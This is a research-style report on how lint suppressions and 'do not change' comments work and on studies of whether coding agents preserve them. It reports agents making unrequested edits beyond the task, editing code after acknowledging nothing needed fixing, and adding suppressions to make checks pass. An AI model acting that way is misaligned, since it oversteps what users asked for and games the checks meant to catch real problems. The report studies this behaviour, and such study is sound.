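4. Months later, somebody changes `30` to `"30"`. TypeScript reports the wrong type, because no comment is there to hide it.

With `@ts-ignore`, step 3 never happens, so the comment stays in the file and hides the mistake in step 4. Klocwork gives this danger as the reason for its rule *JS.TS.PREFER.TS.EXPECT.ERROR*, which recommends `@ts-expect-error` instead. It adds that the only way to find out whether an `@ts-ignore` still does anything is to remove it.

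Rust has had the same pair since version 1.81, released in September 2024 (Rust, 2024). `#[expect(unused_variables)]` produces a warning if the compiler finds no unused variable to suppress, while `#[allow(unused_variables)]` does not. If the programmer supplied a reason, the compiler prints it with that warning, so whoever is deciding whether to keep the marker can see why it was added.

Self-checking suppressions can still hide problems they weren't written for, though. TypeScript only checks that the next line contains some error. If the declarations still omit `timeout` and somebody misspells `host`, the one comment hides both errors, and TypeScript won't report it as unused until both are fixed. Rust's version names a check, but a single unused variable is enough to satisfy an `#[expect(unused_variables)]` above a whole function, and the attribute hides all the others.

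The plain form is also sometimes correct. Rust's *Diagnostic attributes* gives an example that declares a variable mutable but modifies it only on Windows, and silences the warning with `#[allow(unused_mut, reason = "this is only modified on some platforms")]`. With `expect`, the compiler would warn on Windows that the expected warning never occurred. Microsoft likewise advises `@ts-ignore` for a line that is an error in one version of TypeScript and valid in another. The forum post *Don't allow, expect! (and be reasonable)* recommends `expect` everywhere and invites counterexamples, and the first reply asks about code built with different versions of Rust. An agent that replaces every plain suppression with a self-checking one would make some of these builds fail.

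The compiler occasionally gets this check wrong. In *Clippy warns about dead code but expect also triggers a warning*, users report that Rust flagged an `expect(dead_code)` as unfulfilled even though the dead-code warning appeared when it was removed, and one of them filed a bug. An agent that trusts the message and deletes the `expect` will get the original warning back.

 

A linter can also check for stale suppressions itself, whichever marker they use. ESLint now warns about unused disable comments by default. This check was previously off by default, and an ESLint proposal set out the change. mypy has an option for this too. Hu and colleagues write that Pylint is the only analyser they know of that can report useless suppressions, but ESLint and mypy can as well.

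The accuracy of these reports depends on the linter's configuration. A user on GitHub describes a project with a slow, complete ESLint configuration and a fast one that skips the rules needing type information. Under the fast one, every comment that disables a skipped rule looks unused, and `eslint --fix` deletes it. This example doesn't involve an agent, but an agent that checks a single file in the quickest way available could do the same damage. Similarly, Pylint raises `no-member` only when it can work out what the object is, so in a sandbox with missing libraries, a suppression that the project needs can look useless.

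### What developers suppress, and why

Hu and colleagues provide the best human baseline. They counted 7,357 Pylint suppressions in 46 popular open-source Python projects, which is 1.1 per 1,000 lines of code, or about one for every six files. The salt project had 3,200 of them, while 14 projects had none.

| Kind of warning | Share of the 7,357 suppressions |
|---|---|
| Breach of a coding convention | 35.5% |
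| Catching too broad a class of error | 18.4% |
| Something unused | 13.9% |
| Possible run-time error or bug | 10.4% |
| Something undefined | 10.3% |
| Code too complex | 6.1% |
| Redundant construct | 2.7% |
| Security | 0.5% |
| Other | 2.2% |

The largest group of suppressions concerns naming and style, where leaving the code unchanged does no harm to the program. But roughly a fifth cover possible bugs or undefined names, where a wrong judgement could cause a crash.

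In the ten projects whose history Hu and colleagues followed, the number of suppressions generally rose over time, with occasional jumps when developers set out to clear their warnings. The dvc developers added 55 in a single commit. The number can also fall without anyone fixing the code. It went from 530 to 230 in dgl when developers deleted 199 files, and from 290 to 105 in kedro when developers moved to another linter. Suppressions that disappear usually do so within months, but in August 2023 yapf still had some from April 2015.

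Half of all suppressions no longer silenced anything. These useless suppressions made up 60.7% of those covering a block of code and 46% of those on a single line. The kind of warning mattered more. The ten projects had 27 working suppressions and 124 useless ones for `no-member`, the warning in the `config.timeout` example, but 172 working and 21 useless ones for access to another object's private attributes.

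Hu and colleagues examined 1,537 suppression histories and found 59 cases, about 4%, in which a suppression came to hide additional warnings that the developers had probably never seen. They counted warnings without tracking each one, so the true number is higher. In one test file, a comment on line 15 originally suppressed three warnings about one private attribute. It later hid 56 more about a different attribute, all at least 264 lines away. In another file, a suppression on a method hid no warnings until somebody changed the parent class of the method's class. It then began to hide one, although nobody had touched its line.

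*Quieting the Static*, the earlier study from 2023, covers Java projects that use the bug finders FindBugs or SpotBugs. Of 1,425 such projects, only 91 had suppression annotations in the code. Two of the researchers read a sample of 340 annotations and classified each. They judged 61% to be unactionable, meaning that the tool had matched its pattern correctly but the code needed no change. Another 34% were technical debt, meaning real problems that somebody had left unfixed, and most of these would have been easy to fix. Only 4% were false positives. (The paper's table prints 101 cases of technical debt, but its subcategories add up to 116, which also fits the percentage and the total.)

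That 4% is much lower than the share in the Python data from Hu and colleagues, where 63 of 206 silenced warnings are false positives. Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions. The Java study puts another 34% under "wrong tool assumption", for example when a tool requires a method that the class doesn't need. Hu and colleagues count some similar failures, such as a linter mishandling a testing framework, as false positives.

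Postponed or abandoned repairs make up more than twice as large a share of the Java data as of the Python data, and this difference is harder to dismiss. Developers had decided that a fix was too much work for too little benefit in only 26 of the 206 Python cases, and one more warning was about unfinished code. But the Java researchers inferred motives from the code, while Hu and colleagues also read commit messages and discussions and wrote to developers. Either way, a suppression is weak evidence that the code it covers is correct.

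### How often anyone writes the reason down

Neither study measured how often developers give a reason for a suppression. The *Quieting the Static* dataset records the `justification` field of FindBugs annotations, but the paper doesn't report how often developers filled it in. Hu and colleagues mention that many commits included no reason for adding or removing a suppression. They tried to recover the reasons for 113 suppressions by reading the code change, the commit message and any related discussion. Where these didn't explain the suppression, they reproduced the warning and tried to work out a reason, but they still found none for 36 of the 113.

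The Rust proposal that introduced the `reason` field says programmers occasionally explain a lint setting in a comment but "more often" leave the reason unstated, though it gives no count. The closest figure comes from computer security. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) studied exceptions added to Sigma rules, a format for detecting attacks in log files. Of the 1,203 suppression commits it could match to a message, 30.9% had wording that gave a reason, compared with 3.0% of other revisions. The paper warns against relying on the percentage because most of the messages are terse. The percentage also describes commit messages, which someone reading only the file would not see.

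### Suppressions that have left the source file

A team that turns on a new rule in an old codebase may face thousands of warnings at once. ESLint (2025) added a way to handle this in version 9.24.0, called bulk suppressions. The team enables the rule as an error and runs `eslint --suppress-all --fix`. ESLint repairs what it can and records the rest in `eslint-suppressions.json`:

```json
{
  "src/orders.js": {
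    "no-undef": { "count": 2 }
  }
}
```

As ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* explains, the suppressions file stores only the number of violations for each rule in each source file, without line numbers or reasons. If the file records two `no-undef` errors for `orders.js` and a third appears, ESLint reports all three because it can't tell which one is new. Therefore, if somebody fixes one old error and introduces another, the count is still two and ESLint reports nothing.

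According to the announcement, ESLint prints a warning when a recorded violation no longer occurs, but the current documentation, *Bulk Suppressions*, describes an error and a failing exit code. The lint run can therefore fail after an agent properly fixes an undefined name. Running `eslint --prune-suppressions` resolves this by removing the outdated entry.

No comment in `orders.js` indicates that two names are undefined, that this violates a lint rule, or that the team has postponed fixing it. An agent could copy the pattern into a new function and learn of the problem only when ESLint reports three errors, two of them old. If it moves the function to another file, ESLint treats the violations there as new. Before version 10.1.0, editors that used ESLint's programming interface had no built-in way to apply the suppressions file, so they could still underline these errors. ESLint (2026)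 added one in that version, so an editor can now hide them too.

Moving the backlog out of the code helps readers interpret the suppressions that remain inline. The Rush Stack tools include an unofficial ESLint patch that came before the official feature and was meant to keep the inline comment rare and "a directive written by humans." If a team follows that practice, an inline suppression is a sign that somebody thought about that particular line, while an entry in the JSON file usually means only that the violation was there when the team enabled the rule.

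### What an agent can infer

Both studies observed human developers, not coding agents, so these inferences are based on how the markers work and why people use them.

An agent can infer from a bare suppression that the line once produced a warning, or that somebody expected it to, but not which warning. It can usually identify the warning by removing the marker in a scratch copy and running the linter with the project's full configuration. If no warning appears, the marker may be stale, but the code on that line may still be needed.

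A coded suppression gives the agent something to investigate. If `no-member` is suppressed on `config.timeout`, searching the settings code or running a short test will often show whether the attribute exists at runtime. The lint code alone doesn't prove that anyone made a considered decision, because Ruff can add a coded `noqa` to every offending line with one command, and the author may have been another agent trying to get a check to pass. Still, leaving the line unchanged is a sensible default while investigating, since 145 of the 206 silenced warnings in the Python sample were false positives, matters of convention or problems in third-party code. The investigation is still worthwhile because about a third of the suppressions in the Java figures covered real problems.

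A stated reason can show which of the three histories is true. "Set by `load_settings()`" means that the warning is false, and the agent can open that function to confirm it. "Remove after the upgrade to version 3" means that somebody postponed a repair until after the upgrade. *Don't allow, expect!* makes the same point about people, arguing that an explicit reason makes mistakes easier to spot because it exposes an assumption that may be wrong now or later. However, no linter checks the text of the reason, even when the marker is self-checking.

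Vague reasons may make readers more confident without making them more accurate. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) asked programmers to judge whether postconditions, statements of what must be true after a function has run, were correct. Comments didn't improve their accuracy overall. Programmers who saw an under-specified comment were less accurate than those whose comment matched the postcondition exactly, and more confident than those who saw no comment. The experiment tested people, not agents, and the comments explained assertions rather than suppressions. But "needed for compatibility" beside a `# noqa` is similarly under-specified, because it doesn't specify what the line must stay compatible with or how an agent could check. The joke reason in the Rust forum post, "I just like them, okay?", is more informative because it shows that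 the programmer wanted those names, which rules out a false warning or a postponed repair.

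## Why do coding agents change code that was meant to stay as it is?

A stated reason only helps if the agent reads it, gives it some weight and keeps it when writing the code back. Suppose a file contains this:

```python
# DO NOT CHANGE: the load balancer drops idle connections after 60 seconds
TIMEOUT = 37
```

A user asks an agent to stop slow downloads from failing. There are four points at which the marker can get lost.

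| Where it gets lost | What happens in this file | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | The agent searches for `TIMEOUT`, sees only the second line and edits it | Weak: one benchmark has a figure for unread files, but it also includes files read needlessly |
| Weighing it against the task | The agent reads the comment and still sets the timeout to 120 | Good for unneeded edits in general |
| Falling back on habit | The agent writes `TIMEOUT = 30`, a more common value | One study of rules in prompts, with most failures in two tasks |
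| Writing the code back | The agent regenerates the file without the comment | Measurements on docstrings and function bodies |

The last column draws on related experiments, none of which tracked an intent annotation. They show that agents make this kind of mistake, but not how often an annotation is lost as a result.

### Lines the agent never reads

Agents find code in a repository mostly by searching. For *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that the harnesses locate code with text search, file-name patterns and syntax parsing. A case-sensitive search for `TIMEOUT` returns the assignment above but not the comment, which doesn't contain the word. If the comment had begun "Keep TIMEOUT below 60", the same search would have found it.

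Some harness prompts require the agent to read code before editing it. Claude Code's prompt has a general rule against proposing changes to unread code. Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding harness, also forbids editing a file in the same turn that the agent first reads it. According to the edit tool's description in OpenCode, an open-source harness, an edit will fail if the agent hasn't read the file, but Barbaste and colleagues found no code that checks this. Even an agent that has read part of a file before editing it can miss a marker on line 12 if it read only lines 200 to 250.

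*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement. It used a language model to judge from the logs whether agents had read the files a task required. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 failed this check in 23% of function-writing tasks, and OpenHands, an open-source harness, with GPT-5 failed it in 39% of file-management tasks. But agents also failed if they read files they didn't need, so the share of tasks in which they missed a required file could be much lower.

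### Correct code that agents edit anyway

An agent can also know that code is fine and still change it because the task seems to call for a change. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* with a benchmark called FixedBench. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a part of SWE-bench that engineers have checked, and applied the correct fix to each repository before giving the agent the original bug report. The agent could run the tests, and the latest commit contained the fix. The right response was to leave the code alone, though the agent could add tests or documentation.

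Gloaguen and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 mini in Codex CLI, Gemini 3 Pro in Gemini CLI, and Qwen3.5-122B in Qwen Code. They also ran GPT-5.3 Codex in Sorcar, an open-source harness. The agents made unneeded code changes in 35% to 65% of tasks when they were given only the bug report.

For two of the models, they varied the prompt. These are the shares of tasks in which the agent correctly left the code alone:

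| Prompt | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the codebase to address the report | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it, or make no changes if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

When the prompt only asked the agent to reproduce the bug first, Sonnet 4.6 did no better and GPT-5.4 mini did worse. Both models improved a lot when the prompt also described making no changes as acceptable. The added wording didn't measurably reduce their success on the ordinary version of the benchmark, where the bugs still exist.

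The transcripts help explain this. Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to label what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run. When the prompt only asked it to reproduce and fix the bug, Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged in 79.5% of runs that the bug was already fixed, but left the code alone in only 65.5%. So in at least 14% of runs, it edited the code despite acknowledging that there was nothing to fix. About a fifth of the labels GPT-5.4 assigned were wrong when checked against human labels, but the pattern fits the effect of the prompts.

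In 87.1% of the Sonnet 4.6 runs that ended in an unneeded edit after the plain bug report, the agent fixed a similar problem that the report hadn't described. Intent annotations mark code that looks like a problem, so an agent searching for something to fix could easily change that code. The link to annotated code is an inference, because FixedBench doesn't record whether any of the edited code had an annotation.

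Better evidence that the code was correct helped only somewhat. When the repository already had a passing test for the bug, the share of code correctly left unchanged rose to 72.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 70.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. Without the version history or a prepared environment, it fell to 50.0% and 52.5%. More reasoning had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 mini's share, which was 61.5% at low effort and 65.8% at extra-high effort. The increase is probably noise, since the main results give 60.5% for what appears to be the same extra-high setting.

 

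The prompt that worked best also made agents more likely to leave incorrect code alone. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared 150 tasks in which a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had already applied an incorrect fix. Given only the bug report, Sonnet 4.6 wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of these tasks and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. When the prompt gave them the option to make no changes, those figures rose to 81.3% and 93.6%.

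Sonnet 4.6 left badly fixed code alone about as often as correctly fixed code. The two sets of tasks differ, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the agents were responding partly to signs that someone had already dealt with the bug, whether or not the fix worked. If agents treat intent annotations as the same kind of sign, the annotations will protect deliberate code, but also code whose annotations are out of date.

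FixedBench would not detect some damage to markers, because its scoring ignores changed lines that begin with a comment symbol. An agent that deleted only the "DO NOT CHANGE" line would get full credit. But removing `# noqa: F401` from the end of an import would count as a failure, because that line begins with code.

An earlier blog post from the ETH SRI Lab reports different figures, which are easy to confuse with the paper's. It tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 135 from AGENTbench. GPT-5.4 mini left the code alone in 24% of tasks, in 30% when asked to reproduce the bug first, and in 77% when told it could also make no changes. The 24% baseline is far lower than the paper's, and asking the model to reproduce the bug helped a little, whereas in the paper it hurt. In both samples, the large gain came from explicitly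 giving the model the option to do nothing.

### Edits that somebody else made

Agents sometimes make the opposite mistake and keep code they should have changed. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user who edits the code while an agent is fixing a bug in it. The edits were small and plausible but wrong, so even the correct fix failed the tests when combined with them. In each run, the harness tried up to three times to apply the edit, each time with a message attributing it to the user.

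The success rate fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models and 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, and Qwen3-Coder-480B lost the most, at 16.5. The other models were GLM 5.1, MiniMax M2.5 and M2.7, Qwen 3.7 Max, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Tan and colleagues then examined failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved without interference. In 63.3% of these runs, the user's conflicting behaviour remained at the end.

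Keeping the user's code was a failure in this experiment only because the edits were deliberately wrong. If the edits had been strange but necessary, keeping them would have been correct. In a control experiment with harmless user edits, the average success rate of seven models changed by only 0.1 points, so the interruption alone did not cause the failures.

The models also failed in different ways. The user's conflicting code remained in more than 70% of the examined failures for both MiniMax models and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but in only 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which more often replaced it with other incorrect code. In general, models that challenged the user's edit more frequently had smaller drops in score. Because SWE-Touch rewards overriding what a person wrote, a high score doesn't show that a model will respect markers, and might even mean that it is less likely to.

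One comparison by Tan and colleagues comes fairly close to testing an annotation. For four of the models, they also applied the edits without the message from the user. GLM 5.1 did slightly better with the message, while GPT-5.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Qwen 3.7 Max did slightly worse. Telling an agent that a person had made the change had no consistent effect on whether it completed the task, but the comparison doesn't show how often the agent kept the code.

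Information about earlier edits can make agents more likely to remove code that should stay. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents took turns working on the same code. Those given the edit history more often removed at least half of the lines that the previous agent had just added, although the researchers had expected the history to help agents preserve each other's work. The transcripts suggest that the agents often mistook those lines, which served a separate requirement, for a failed attempt at their own task.

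In FixedBench, by contrast, Sonnet 4.6 had checked the version history in 63.8% of the runs where it correctly left the code alone and in 31.4% of the other runs. This is probably because the latest commit there had fixed the bug the agent was given. An agent sharing code with others needs to know what each change is for, and a bare "do not change" comment doesn't include that information either.

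### The more usual way to write it

Programmers often mark code because it departs from the usual pattern, which a model has seen far more often in training. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) tested how well models follow rules that conflict with such patterns. Each programming task came with six rules, two of which prohibited the approach the model would probably have chosen. The main experiment had 247 complete runs with seven combinations of models, including Claude Opus and DeepSeek models. The models satisfied 99.8% of the ordinary rules and 90.5% of the rules that conflicted with the usual patterns.

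However, most of that gap comes from two tasks. All 36 failures that Tang attributes to habit occurred in web-interface tasks with rules about CSS, the language that controls how a page looks. One task banned inline styles, which put formatting directly on each element, but the models used them in 19 of 21 runs. Those 36 failures were among 46 on rules of this kind.

A smaller follow-up with Claude Opus tested eight prohibitions unrelated to CSS. The model obeyed seven of them every time but broke the eighth, a ban on Python's `urllib` module, in all nine runs. It wrote the network connection by hand, as the rule required, but then imported `urllib.parse` to split up the URL. Tang points out that a ban on a whole family of functions may be easier to break than a ban on one function.

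The models followed most of these rules without difficulty and a few hardly ever, so the 9.3-point gap shouldn't be read as the general risk to unusual code. Switching between terse tags and full sentences made a difference of only 0.3 points. The rules were in the prompt and the models were writing new code, so we can only infer that the same habits would lead an agent to "correct" an unusual line in an existing file. A plausible example is shortening Rust's `_guard` to `_`.

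### Rules that slip during a session

Agents may also follow a rule at first and neglect it later. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects, mostly with Sonnet 4.6 and some with Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Every session except the controls had an instruction file requiring the agent to begin each new or modified function with the comment `// @tracked`. None of the 1,669 functions in the control sessions had the comment, so its appearance elsewhere shows that the agent was following the instruction.

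McMillan varied the length of the instruction file from 25 to 500 lines, the position of the rule within it, the number of instruction files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule. None of these had a detectable effect. The evidence for no effect is stronger for length and contradiction than for position and number of files, where a difference of up to about 6 percentage points remains possible.

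Compliance did fall as the session went on. Each additional function the agent wrote had, on average, 5.6% lower odds of carrying the comment. If an agent marks 70% of functions at one point, this trend implies about 57% ten functions later, because the odds fall from 2.33 to 2.33 × 0.944¹⁰ ≈ 1.31. The decline was steep when the agent built an analytics dashboard, but there was no overall decline when it added a login system. McMillan noticed the trend during the analysis and recommends replicating it before relying on it.

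The task mattered more. Agents marked 45.1% of functions when they refactored an existing sidebar, compared with 71.3% when they built the dashboard from scratch. If agents are generally less careful with existing code, that would be a problem for intent annotations, but the study had only one refactoring task, so the cause could be specific to that sidebar.

Adding a new comment is also a different task from preserving an old one. An intent annotation likely has an advantage over a rule in an instruction file because the agent sees it beside the code it applies to, however long the session has lasted. McMillan didn't test for this advantage.

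### Writing the code back

The harness determines how much text a model has to reproduce when it makes an edit. In Claude Code and Mistral Vibe, the model supplies an exact piece of the existing text and a replacement for it, so an edit removes a marker only if the marker is inside that piece and the model leaves it out of the replacement. One of the edit formats in Aider, an open-source harness, makes the model write out the whole file, so any comment the model doesn't repeat is lost. Mistral has removed that risk from Vibe's file-writing tool by limiting it to creating new files.

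Other harnesses, including OpenCode and Nous Research's Hermes, search for sufficiently similar text when the text the model wants to replace isn't in the file word for word. Fewer edits fail this way, but it could also remove markers. If a model quotes a ten-line block from memory and forgets the comment in the middle, an exact matcher rejects the edit, while an approximate one might accept it and delete the comment. Barbaste and colleagues describe the matching rules but didn't test whether this happens.

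Do and colleagues measured whether agents preserve text they were given. In their function-writing tasks, the agent received a function with its docstring (the description at the top) and had to write the body. OpenHands with GPT-5 altered the docstring in 59.3% of tasks, and smolagents, another open-source harness, altered it in 50.5% with the same model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 altered it in 2.2%. In the file-management tasks, some of which involved moving a function to another file, the rates of unrequested changes to a function's code or docstring were 38% for OpenHands and 25% for smolagents, again with GPT-5.

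This is the best evidence that agents lose or reword text unnecessarily. The large difference between agents is encouraging, though it could come from the model or the harness, since Do and colleagues ran Claude Code only with Sonnet 4.5. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. We can probably learn little about ordinary comments from the comparison, because it uses syntax trees, and Python's standard one omits comments. An agent could have dropped a `# noqa` from a moved function without affecting the score.

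### Restraint in harness prompts

The makers of these harnesses know that agents do more than users ask. Barbaste and colleagues found instructions against doing so in the prompts of six of the eleven systems. Claude Code's prompt forbids extra features, refactoring and "improvements" beyond the request, and Hermes's prompt forbids unrequested renaming and reformatting.

Mistral Vibe's wording is the most relevant to intent annotations: "Unused imports may have side effects. Redundant-looking code may be load-bearing." An agent that followed this would leave the Pillow import alone even if the line had no marker.

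The Codex CLI prompt for GPT-5.2 included an instruction not to fix unrelated bugs, but OpenAI has dropped it for newer models. Pi, a deliberately minimal harness, never had such an instruction, and users can add one in their own instruction files. Barbaste and colleagues, who compared source code without running the agents, suggest that prompts are getting shorter because models have learned these norms. That may be true, but they have no evidence that the instructions worked or that models can do without them. In FixedBench, Sonnet 4.6 made unneeded edits in 35% of tasks inside Claude Code. If the version tested had the same rule against unrequested changes, the rule wasn't enough to prevent those edits.

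Vibe's prompt also ranks the sources of instructions, partly to stop text in outside data from taking control of the agent. The user's requests are near the top, followed by the repository's AGENTS.md file, and external data comes last. The levels that Barbaste and colleagues list don't include comments in source files, so it's unclear whether an agent should treat "DO NOT CHANGE" as an instruction or as data.

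### Which losses produce a warning

The checking tools an agent runs after an edit detect the loss of some markers but not others. The table is based on how these tools work, not on tests of agents.

| Marker | Only the marker disappears | The marked code changes too |
|---|---|---|
| `[[fallthrough]];` | GCC warns under `-Wextra` | Nothing, if a `break` replaces the marker |
| `# noqa: F401` | Ruff reports an unused import | Nothing, if the import is also gone |
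| `// @ts-expect-error` | The type error comes back | Nothing, if the new code has no type error |
| "DO NOT CHANGE" comment | Nothing | Nothing |

If an agent accidentally deletes a fallthrough marker, the compiler's warning gives it a chance to put the marker back, but no warning appears if it deletes the comment above `TIMEOUT`. Over many edits, markers that tools can read should therefore survive more often, although none of these studies compared the two kinds.

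The timing of the feedback depends on the harness. OpenCode adds error reports from the editor's language tools to the result of an edit, so the agent can see a new problem immediately. In a harness without this feature, the agent has to run the right command with the right options to see the problem. For example, an agent that builds a C project with `-Wall` alone gets no warning when it removes a `[[fallthrough]]`, just as it gets none when it removes a comment.

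## Which annotations do agents heed, and which do they ignore?

There isn't yet enough evidence to rank annotations by how often agents heed them. A limited search of research papers covered tests of protected regions, edits to generated files, comment deletion and deliberately unusual code. It found no experiment that gave agents marked code and counted how often they respected the marker, and none that compared one kind of marker with another. The search didn't cover fallthrough attributes, unused-value idioms or the removal of `noqa` and `nolint` comments, so direct tests of those may exist.

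That leaves related experiments, in which researchers measured something nearby, and a user report.

| Marker | Closest evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Language attributes such as `[[fallthrough]]` | How compilers react when the marker disappears | None involving agents |
| Unused-value idioms such as `_guard` | How often a model renames things while refactoring | Related experiment, distant |
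| Bare suppressions | Token use with and without the markers, and unrequested changes to nearby code | Related experiments |
| Suppressions with a stated reason | Explanations attached to rules in instruction files | Related experiment, distant |
| Generated-file headers | How often agents edit files unrelated to the task | Related experiment, distant |
| "Do not change" comments | How many ordinary comments survive refactoring, and one complaint about altered code | Related experiment and user report |

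The kind of task may matter at least as much as the kind of annotation. Some agents that write a single function leave nearly all the surrounding code unchanged, while a model that rewrites a whole file for readability removes most of the inline comments.

### Comments during a rewrite

In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) took 230 Java files from a teaching collection of algorithms and asked GPT-5.1 to refactor each one for readability, then fed the result back four more times. The average number of inline comments per file fell from 1.3 to 0.2, with nearly all of the drop in the first round. The total number of comment lines, which includes longer documentation, fell much more slowly.

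Even 0.2 inline comments per file may overstate how many survived. Peitek and colleagues also tested copies of the files with every comment removed, and those copies also ended with about 0.2 inline comments each. GPT-5.1 must have written those comments, so it may also have written some of the ones left in the main run. In one file, three inline comments disappeared in the first round and eight new ones appeared in the second, when the prompt emphasized comments, so comparing only the initial and final counts would have missed the loss.

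In another set of copies, Peitek and colleagues replaced all names and comments with meaningless text. The average number of inline comments again fell from 1.3 to 0.2, so the comments' content made no visible difference to the final count. However, the averages don't show what happened to individual comments, and the scrambled names may have affected the result.

The 85% deletion rate doesn't establish how often agents delete "do not change" comments. Comments in textbook algorithms often describe what the next line does, and removing them can be a reasonable readability edit. A model may well treat a prohibition differently. GPT-5.1 also wasn't running as an agent; it received the code in a single request and wrote all of it out again, whereas many harnesses replace only a few lines at a time. The result is most relevant when a user asks for a whole file to be cleaned up.

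*When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on short Python programs in which refactoring removed some comments and translated others.

The same data are weak evidence about unused-value idioms, where the marker is part of a name. In the first round of general refactoring, GPT-5.1 renamed something on about 9% of lines. When the prompt emphasized naming, it was still renaming something on roughly 20% of lines in later rounds. A model that renames this freely could change Rust's `_guard` to `lock_guard`, which brings back the compiler warning, or to `_`, which releases the lock. But Peitek and colleagues didn't check what happened to names that mark an unused value, and in Java, renaming a variable to `_` wouldn't release a lock.

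### Suppressions

*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) is the only experiment this report found that deliberately removed suppressions, but it studied the effect of code cleanliness in general. It built six minimal pairs of repositories, one clean and one messy, with the same external behaviour. It ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 33 tasks, ten times each per version. The agent passed about the same share of hidden tests on both versions, 91.3% on clean code and 92.1% on messy code. On clean code it used 7.1% fewer input tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

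The two versions of a repository also had different comments, which could have explained the savings. For four of the pairs, Trivedi and Schmitt therefore evened out the comments, stripped markers such as `# noqa`, `// NOSONAR` and `# TODO` from both versions, and ran the tasks again, five times per version. In two of these pairs the amount of commentary had been similar from the start, so the markers were the main thing that changed:

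| Repository | Markers before and after | Token use on clean code relative to messy code, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| sonarcloud-codedatalake | 542, then about 7 | −29.0% | −30.6% |
| genie | 197, then 1 | +5.2% | +3.0% |

Trivedi and Schmitt's figures don't establish their conclusion that suppression markers have "negligible effects on agent trajectories". Each percentage compares the clean version with the messy one, and the markers were stripped from both, so the comparison can only detect an effect that differs between clean and messy code. If stripping the markers had made the agent use 20% more tokens on each version, the percentages would not have changed. The comparison also rests on two repositories and five runs per version, in an experiment where the highest token count among ten identical runs was typically about 2.5 times the lowest.

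Even if this result were sound, it would be weak evidence of whether agents obey annotations, because an agent that deletes `import SpamImagePlugin  # noqa: F401` uses about as many tokens as one that leaves it alone. The original runs might provide better evidence, since four of the pairs had 1,530 markers in total. None of the ten metrics counts how many markers survived, but anyone with the agents' final patches could count them without running another agent.

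Do and colleagues also counted unrequested changes to the code around the target function, including imports. Their count would include the loss of the Pillow import, but not of the comment beside it. In function-writing tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 made such changes in 0.17% of cases. The rate was 0.5% for OpenHands with GPT-5, 4% for smolagents with GPT-5, and 21.5% for smolagents with the smaller Qwen-Coder-30B. In file-management tasks, the rate with GPT-5 rose to 7% for OpenHands and 8.5% for smolagents.

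These rates suggest that a marked import is fairly safe from a capable agent working on something else in the file. They don't cover an agent told to tidy the imports, because none of the tasks asked for a clean-up.

The closest result on suppressions with a stated reason comes from *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026), which reports that comments recording why a rule existed kept instruction files shorter and helped agents satisfy the rules. Those comments explained instructions to an agent rather than lines of source code.

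### Attributes and generated files

Nobody appears to have measured how often agents respond to GCC's warning about a missing fallthrough marker by restoring the marker rather than adding a `break`.

There is almost as little evidence on generated files. Do and colleagues recorded how often agents changed existing files that the task hadn't asked them to change. In file-management tasks, this happened in 1% of cases for smolagents with GPT-5 and 2% for OpenHands with GPT-5, but in 12.5% for OpenHands with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21.5% with Qwen-Coder-30B. The lower rates suggest that a random edit to a generated file is unlikely.

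However, a header is meant to prevent edits that an agent has a reason to make. Suppose a user asks an agent to add a field to a message type, and the agent searches for that type and finds a Go file beginning with `// Code generated by protoc-gen-go. DO NOT EDIT.` An edit to that file may pass every test until somebody runs the generator again. Do and colleagues would have classed the file as related to the task, so their measure doesn't cover this mistake.

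### When written rules work

Several experiments have tested whether agents obey rules written outside the code, and the results vary widely. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,550 pull requests (proposed changes for a project to review) by coding agents in 81 repositories. It found instructions about logging, the messages a program records while it runs, in only 61 pull requests. According to the abstract, agents failed to comply with constructive requests 67% of the time.

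| Where the instruction was | Request | Pull requests | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The issue describing the task | Add logging | 5 | 2 |
| The issue describing the task | Change logging | 8 | 3 |
| The issue describing the task | Remove logging | 2 | 0 |
| An instruction file | Add logging | 36 | 3 |
| An instruction file | Remove debugging messages before committing | 10 | 10 |

The 67% non-compliance rate covers only the 15 instructions in issues, of which agents followed five. Two of the 15 asked for logging to be removed, and none came from instruction files. Of the 36 pull requests covered by an instruction file that asked for more logging, 33 did not comply. The perfect compliance rate for removal may not show that agents followed the instructions, since they might never have added debugging messages in the first place.

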